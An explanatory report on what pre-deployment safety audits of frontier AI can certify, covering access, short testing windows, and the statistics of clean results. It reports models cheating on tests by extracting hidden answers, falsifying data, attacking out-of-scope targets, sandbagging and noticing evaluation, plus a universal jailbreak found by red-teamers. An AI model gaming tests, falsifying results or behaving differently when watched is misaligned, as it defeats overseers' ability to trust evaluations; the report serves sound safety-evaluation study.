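# What pre-deployment safety audits of AI systems can and cannot certify

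## What is a pre-deployment safety audit?

In a pre-deployment safety audit, outsiders examine the safety of an AI system before it is released. The developer lets a small group of them use the system early, usually for days or weeks. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for harmful behaviour, such as lying to the user. The developer receives their findings, some of which become public, and then decides whether and how to release the system.

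Pre-deployment safety auditing is only a few years old, and most of what goes by that name falls short of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, the paper also requires deep access to non-public information. It concludes that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist, though it counts one review of a company's risk report among the first examples at the lowest of its four grades. Current practice is a looser collection of tests and reviews, and people use several words for it as if they meant the same thing.

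### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the system tasks and scores its output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, sets out the steps in order. Evaluators decide why they are testing, define exactly what they mean to measure, choose tests that measure it, fix the procedure, experiment with ways to get the system's best performance, run the tests, and then look for bugs in the tests. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score is cause for concern.

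In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find weaknesses and change tactics as they learn. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a "universal jailbreak" for the model GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that made it produce harmful hacking content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Such a finding shows that the protections can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail, because the attacks weren't a random sample.

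An audit starts with a claim or a rule and reaches a conclusion about it. If a developer claims that its system cannot meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor would ask what evidence the developer has, whether its tests measured that ability or only knowledge of textbook biology, and whether that evidence supports the claim. The evidence may come from evaluations, red-teaming, documents, and interviews with staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of work "confirmation". It distinguishes this from "robustness" work, in which outsiders apply their own methods, and "supplementation", in which they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. The Forum explicitly excludes broader AI auditing from its account.

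### What the testers have in front of them

A chatbot that can browse the web and run code is built around a model, the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. To open a web page, the model can only produce text requesting it. A second piece of software, the harness, carries out the request, returns the page, keeps track of the steps so far and lets the model try again when something fails. The developer adds safeguards such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. The product is all of these together, plus the developer's standing instructions and the window the customer types into.

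The model also changes while the developer trains it. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and the one a tester examines may differ slightly from the one customers get a week later.

Audit results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a system can do. A chatbot asked once to break into a practice network may fail, but it may succeed with better tools, a harness that preserves the important details of a long session, and a hundred attempts. OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, with results still improving at the top of the range. A score therefore applies to a model used with a particular harness and budget. Readers who don't know the harness and budget can't tell whether a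 low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

Testers may want the chatbot both with and without its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, asks for versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, which help testers estimate how hard the safeguards would be to get past. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract after getting past them.

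### Who the evaluators are and how far in they get

A few organizations come up repeatedly in these audits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that mostly measures how long and how difficult a task an AI system can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for deception, including "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. SecureBio covers biology. The two main government bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* dates its evaluation team to November 2023. CAISI also began as an AI Safety Institute, according to *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025).

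All of these are usually called "third-party evaluators". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, defines the term more strictly. It classes in-house evaluation as first-party, evaluation under contract to the developer as second-party, and only independent evaluation as third-party. By these definitions, much pre-release testing is closer to second-party than its name suggests, because outsiders can rarely access an unreleased model without signing an agreement.

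How much auditors can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, a tester types requests and reads replies, much as a customer would. White-box access lets the tester inspect the numbers inside the network, watch them change as the model works, or retrain the model to see how its behavior changes. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the model's written reasoning before it answers, a version without safeguards, or the developer's internal documents. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only black-box access and that deeper access was very limited. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have also not covered developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the safeguards a company applies to its own use of AI.

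The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

### One engagement from start to finish

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with an unusually frank account of the terms.

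The audit began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then gave METR access over the internet to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its harness. This grey-box access is better than most evaluators get.

METR ran the model on its existing suite of software tasks, which it uses to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It also checked the runs for cheating, meaning getting credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the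 expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests.

The result then hung on a decision about bookkeeping.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

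METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that it did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Auditors call information like these scores a representation, which means that the audited company asserts it and the auditor uses it without checking it independently. Using the scores this way was not improper, and METR was open about it, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would probably assume that it came from METR's own tests.

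OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's draft before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential material, not conclusions about risk, and it reports that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". SecureBio has a stricter written rule. Developers may see a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance.

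In a typical release, the developer then includes some version of the outsiders' findings in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Brundage and colleagues note that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them. Many cards also omit details of method. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

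Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer's own staff check whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, apply safeguards if it has, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Findings from outside evaluators can inform each stage and lead to fixes, more tests or a delay, but the evaluators cannot veto the release.

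### Who sets the terms

Participation is mostly voluntary. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is not a regulation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. NPR also found no law that requires third-party evaluations. Among the cases in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Illinois comes closest. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, which is different from testing each model before release.

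Since the developer can decline an audit, it has most of the leverage. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators have some independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and of the fifteen model evaluation reports it lists, it produced three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement. But those models were already public. To evaluate an unreleased model, METR needs the developer's permission, and it has acknowledged that this need and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

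Evaluators' weak leverage matters most after they find something wrong. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports issued between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The 86% includes any faults that companies fixed quietly as well as those they ignored, and Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American institutes that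 led developers to fix problems before launch. The sample also includes academic reports, so it covers more than pre-release work. Still, someone who reads an adverse finding usually cannot tell from the public record whether the fault remains.

### Reporting a test and certifying a system

The chatbot's evaluators might write, "Over six days we gave this checkpoint, without its filters, 120 hacking tasks using our own harness, and it completed four." Anyone with the same access could check that statement, and it stays true whatever happens later. If they instead wrote, "This chatbot is safe to release," they would be certifying the system rather than reporting a test. To support that claim, they would need an agreed standard of what counts as safe, evidence on every serious route to harm and not only hacking, some knowledge of the filters and monitoring, and a reason to think that customers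 will get the same system. Six days of testing supplies almost none of this. Today's pre-deployment reviews produce evidence almost entirely for statements of the first kind, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for certification.

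## How much can auditors examine in the time they are given?

The six-day test in that example is about normal. In publicly documented cases, outside testers have mostly had between three days and three weeks with a new model before its release.

### How long testers have had

The length of a "test window" can mean either days of access or days of testing. Access runs from the day the developer lets the testers in until the day it shuts them out or launches the model. A team that gets a model a week before launch may spend the first day connecting its software and the last two writing up its results, which leaves four days for testing. Developers and evaluators often publish only one of the two figures.

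The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected figures on testing time from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. The list began as research by an AI model, with spot checks and corrections, and miclchen refers readers to the original sources for verified information, so a figure that rests on the list alone deserves less trust. Three of the models also have first-hand accounts. METR described its own work on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report outside tests of those models.

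| Model and release | Testers | Access | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | not stated | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | from 10 July | three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | from 22 September | less than a week | miclchen |
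| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | from 4 November | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | not stated | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | one week | at least 2 to 3 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | not stated | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | one week | not stated | Anthropic |
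| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | not stated | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | not stated | OpenAI |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since fifteen working days make three weeks. For GPT-5, nobody has said publicly whether METR kept its access until launch day. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, so testing ended two weeks before release.

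Many audit windows are unpublished, and the published ones can't be treated as representative. METR listed its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but gave no number of days. Its public list dates its Claude Opus 5.5 report to 22 September 2026 but gives no window. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that Apollo had three days but gave no period for the UK institute, SecureBio or the security firm Irregular. Some testers get no window at all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, a decision first reported by the Financial Times. An average of the published windows would leave out every refusal, and we can't tell whether the undisclosed windows were longer or shorter.

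### The European benchmark of 20 business days

For comparison, Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, treats a period of "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and most methods of evaluating a model. In the code, systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, has the same figure for substantially novel systems.

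The code's wording is softer than a floor, though people often call it one. "Most" allows for risks and methods that need less time, or more, and "appropriate" describes good practice rather than a fixed minimum. The sentence also doesn't distinguish outside testers from the developer's own, so a three-day outside test doesn't by itself show that a developer broke the code.

The benchmark of twenty business days is equivalent to four weeks. METR's access to GPT-5 met it if that access lasted until the eve of the launch, since there were twenty weekdays from 10 July to 6 August 2025. METR's work on the model lasted only three weeks. All the later windows in the table fall well short of the benchmark. The window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was two weeks, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays, and the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

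### Where the days go

METR published a dated log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final, but a day later it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and published on the 19th. Except for some results labelled as coming from the early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, so work on the main results began eight days into the window.

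Auditors first have to set up the test, and small incompatibilities at this stage can change it. The interface OpenAI supplied to METR had no setting for requesting several replies at once, so METR's harness used more tokens for each step. METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used.

To see whether a different harness would elicit better performance from the model, METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple one that condenses the model's earlier work when its memory fills up. Both seemed to do worse than METR's harness, but the comparison was rough because infrastructure problems kept METR from running them on the same set of tasks.

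The main runs covered 170 tasks, and grading them required staff to read some runs as well as count passes. An automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those and judged that 14 were real cheating. Scoring the 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint to check whether the model or the task was at fault, and found seven faulty tasks. Some assumed tools that the model did not have, and others were ambiguous. Removing those seven raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

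Checking for signs of deliberate underperformance takes even longer, because testers have to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some by hand and some with a monitor, and said it hoped to cover all its main runs in future. On 5 November, it sent OpenAI questions about the model's training. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November, and METR relied on those answers without checking them.

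### A seven-day budget

Suppose a team has seven days to find out whether a model can carry out hacking tasks. The team has 50 tasks and wants the model to attempt each one six times, because a model that fails once may succeed on another try. Each attempt lasts eight hours.

50 tasks × 6 attempts × 8 hours = 2,400 agent-hours

With 20 sessions running in parallel, day and night, that takes 120 hours, or five days. In theory, the team can spend day one on setup and elicitation, days two to six on the runs, and day seven on grading, reading and writing, but this leaves no spare time.

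| What happens | Valid runs by the end of day six | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 300 | 6 |
| A rate limit allows only 10 sessions | 150 | 3 |
| The developer replaces the checkpoint after three days of runs | 120 | 2.4 |
| Two tasks turn out to be broken | 288 | 6 on 48 tasks, none on two |
| Each run needs 29 hours | 80 | 1.6 |

A rate limit caps how much a tester can use the developer's servers, and it may apply to tokens as well as sessions. If each run could use METR's 32 million tokens, the 300 runs might need 9.6 billion, or about 1.3 million a minute for five days. Under a cap of half a million a minute, they would take thirteen days. The team could give the model fewer tokens per run. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this would have lowered measured performance only slightly, since METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. It would lower performance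 much more on tests like the UK institute's simulated networks, where results were still improving at 100 million.

Replacing the checkpoint is the most damaging of the ordinary mishaps because it undoes finished work. The team could keep its old results and report them as applying to an earlier version, as METR did with some of its own. To apply them to the new version, it would need reason to think the two behave alike.

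If testers notice a broken task in time, they can rerun it six times in eight hours, provided six sessions are free. But testers usually find the fault by reading failed runs, and this team has left its reading to day seven. By then a rerun would take a third of the remaining time, and one started in the last eight hours couldn't finish. The team can't read every transcript either. At half an hour each, 300 transcripts would take 150 hours, and five people have 40 hours between them on the last day. They would have to let a monitor choose what they read, as METR did.

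The 29-hour row comes from a test in which OpenAI's own experts had GPT-6 Astra try to break into a web browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. The test took 41 hours in total, more than half of the three days that Apollo had with the same model. As models become able to work for longer, auditors can fit fewer attempts at the most important tasks into a fixed period.

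### What testers complained of in July 2026

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they reached its cap quickly and could not run large evaluations before the release.

Money was the other constraint. Harder tests take more computing power, and good material for them is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for a tougher version of a well-known hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that the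 short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arose because companies give access voluntarily and testers "have to stay on their good side".

Axios did not say how many testers had reported shorter windows, and the published figures only partly support their reports. The UK institute's time fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days with its successor. METR's fell from three weeks with GPT-5 to two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, so short windows are not new. Testing a model properly takes longer than it did in 2024, so even a constant window would feel shorter to testers.

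### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. It launched the model on 5 February. Anthropic did not say when Apollo's access ended, but Apollo had at most eight working days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

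Apollo was looking for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developer and users intend. In preliminary testing it found no egregious cases, but the model's outputs very often mentioned that it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo believed it could not learn much more without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It decided to give no formal assessment and stated, in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

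The UK institute had three working days with an early version of the same model. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of it. It added that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and no other routes to harm, and that the model might behave differently in a real setting. Apollo, by contrast, decided that its partial results would not support an assessment. Both decisions are defensible, and Anthropic said openly that Apollo's work was inconclusive. But anyone who skims the system card for the names of outside testers will count Apollo among them, although it gave no assessment.

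A longer window might not have been enough. The problem was with Apollo's existing tests, so running more of them would not have helped. Apollo needed new experiments, and nobody can promise to finish that kind of research in 20 business days.

### How far preparation can replace time

Developers have reason to keep testing windows short, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits and a competitor may launch first. Testing can start earlier, but testers then spend their time on checkpoints that customers will never use. Checking early findings against the final model partly solves this problem. The UK institute, for example, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final version.

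Evaluators can also do much of the work before the model arrives. They can write tasks, build harnesses and train graders months ahead, then use them on one model after another. OpenAI similarly argues for using the same private red-teaming companies for each launch, because the testers learn its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks.

METR's two interrupted weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were probably enough for the question it had to answer. It had spent three weeks on GPT-5 that summer, and in November it only had to judge whether the new model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on the old one. It already had the tasks, the harness and a record of earlier models to compare against. The answer also had a wide margin for error. METR's main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, which rose to about 5 hours 15 when it left out the faulty tasks and counted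 every cheat as a success. It considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophes it was assessing, so an error of a factor of two would not have changed the conclusion.

METR no longer had that margin when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because prepared tests save time only if they still work on the model being tested. METR again had a suite ready, but the model cheated too often for METR to get a robust estimate. Discarding the affected runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

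Automated testing has a similar limit. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning, and tested it in six environments. In one environment, Apollo ran a research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. Apollo ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts that explained the harm false data would do, and found no false labels. It still did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and because Apollo had limited time for testing.

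Automation can also make testers depend on the system they are testing. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with its own evaluation this way, but judged the risk insignificant for this model because it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals.

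Differences in the time allowed can make results from trials with human participants hard to compare. In one Anthropic trial, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with a model's help. The Claude Opus 4 group had two days and scored 0.50 on average, the Opus 4.6 group had three days and scored 0.52, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days and scored 0.61. Groups with more time scored higher. Anthropic noted that the different conditions might explain some of the differences, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less useful than Opus 4.5 or its users scored lower because they had one day less.

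Follow-up is the hardest part to prepare for, because it depends on what the tests find. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration to verify the fix. When testing Astra, the institute built a new test from recent real incidents and saw the model attack simulated targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the targets might be simulated, so it was unclear whether it would have attacked real ones. The institute was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published the system card and released the model.

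## What does a clean test result prove?

Apollo ran its research task on GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times and found false data in 17 runs. This showed that the model can falsify data on this task, and no later test could overturn that finding. The 20,000 runs with prompts explaining the harm were all clean, but they don't prove that the model can't falsify data when given those prompts, because it might still do so on run 20,001. Clean runs can only put an upper limit on how often a failure happens, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

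### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails at the same rate, p, on every trial. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the luckier a tester would have to be to see no failures. By convention, statisticians stop putting a result down to luck when its probability falls below 5%. The highest failure rate that fits a clean result is therefore the p that solves

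(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a tester would get n clean trials less than one time in twenty. For Apollo's 20,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. That is less than a tenth of the 0.17% Apollo saw without the extra prompts, so the prompts clearly made a difference on that task.

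By the same arithmetic, a model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a billion uses at that rate | Testing time if each trial takes a day and 20 run at once |
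|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 100 million | a day and a half |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 500 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 411 years |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Clean results from 3,000 trials are enough to support a claim that a failure occurs in at most one of every thousand conversations. That rate may be acceptable to a developer if the failure is a rude reply, but it would be unacceptable if the failure is giving working instructions to make a pathogen.

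With very few trials, 3/n overstates the limit, so it is better to solve the equation exactly. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early checkpoint of it on two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The two models made five attempts in total at each project, and all of them failed. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only two of the five attempts at each project, and two failures alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%.

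The limit also covers only failures the grader would have noticed. In an earlier check, METR's automated monitor for sandbagging caught 79% of artificial examples. If a monitor misses a fifth of real failures, the limit after n clean trials rises from 3/n to about 3.8/n.

### Three million trials

A tester needs three million clean trials to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. This is feasible for short prompts. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the test uses 3 billion tokens, which would take 100 hours over a connection capped at half a million tokens a minute. Another model would have to grade the replies, since no team could read three million of them.

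A test of three million tasks is infeasible for agents that work on each task all day. With 20 sessions running in parallel, it would take about 411 years, and even with 1,000 sessions it would take more than eight. If each run used the 32 million tokens METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the test would use 96 trillion tokens. A team with five days and 20 sessions could complete 100 day-long tasks. If all 100 were clean, the failure rate could still be 3%.

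The testers would also run out of long tasks. METR has said it has very few that take a person more than 20 hours, so a large number of long trials would mostly repeat the same tasks.

### When trials don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests the model will receive after release. Safety tests often break both assumptions.

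Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests, rewords each one 100 times and gets 10,000 refusals. These count as about 10,000 independent trials if the wording decides whether the model refuses, but only 100 if the underlying request is all that matters. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% in the first case and 3% in the second. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere in between, and the tester can't work it out from refusals alone.

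To look for misaligned behaviour, METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios in which the model could cancel a call to the emergency services, blackmail someone or leak information. The model took the harmful action in none of the 30 runs. If the three scenarios share one failure rate, it is probably below about 10%. But the scenarios are a sample of only three from all the situations that might lead a model to do harm, and three clean results are consistent with failure in up to 63% of those situations. METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions from the model reasoning it had read.

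OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* acknowledges a related weakness in its error bars. OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which measures how much the model varies on the same problem but misses much of the variation between problems. The card warns that this can make the error bars too narrow, especially when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If every attempt failed, resampling produces only failures, so the error bars have zero width no matter how few attempts there were.

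Users can also change. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one in ten conversations with people in severe distress, and such conversations make up 1 in 100,000 of those from which the test sample is drawn. A test of 10,000 conversations would probably include none. Then someone builds a counselling app on the model, and the share rises to 1 in 100. The overall failure rate is now 1 in 1,000, more than three times the limit the clean test had set, although the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small public trial, but they note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

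An adversary deliberately violates the assumption of random sampling. In a random sample, a request that works once in 100,000 times hardly affects the result, but an attacker who finds a request that works will send it again and share it with others. The rule of three also helps the attacker, because a jailbreak that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

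OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 suggest how much a result can depend on whether the attacks were adapted to the model. OpenAI reused attacks from its work on earlier models instead of commissioning new human red-teaming. On attacks developed against o3-mini, that model gave acceptable answers 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI said o3-mini's low score was not unexpected, because the attacks had been developed against it alone. The effect isn't uniform, since on a set created for the product deep research, deep research scored 67%, near the top, while GPT-4.5 scored 46%. Still, GPT-4.5's scores measure how it handled attacks meant for other systems, and someone who adapted attacks to GPT-4.5 would probably succeed more often.

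### What reliability engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem with computers in aircraft and other critical systems long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work on it began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours (about 342,000 years) of testing without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 342 years.

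In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They examined two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli found that these models still needed too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail at once only once in 100 million uses. But the same difficult input may make both fail, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates.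 A developer who multiplies the failure rates of layered safeguards also assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They observed that the reliability required of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate, so a program might meet the requirement without anyone being able to show that it does. Littlewood later described the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

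Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. After any major change to the software, it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

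Another calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose a tester doesn't know the failure rate and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So after 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is about 1 in 2, and the chance that the next billion will all be clean is about 1 in 100,000. A tester with good reason to think the failure impossible could be much more confident, but the extra confidence would have to come from that reason.

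In ordinary engineering, some of the confidence in a clean test result comes from knowing how the system works. AI testers have less of this knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's abilities emerge during training rather than being built one by one, and that developers learn what a model can do only when they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

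### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean results alike, but a model that refuses two harmful requests may have had a one in a thousand chance of answering one and a one in a trillion chance of answering the other. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use that difference to predict failures nobody has seen yet.

A request's "elicitation probability" is the chance that a single reply to it will show the bad behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the same request hundreds of times and counting the bad replies. If the tester can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word, they can calculate the chance of one particular harmful reply directly, with much less computation.

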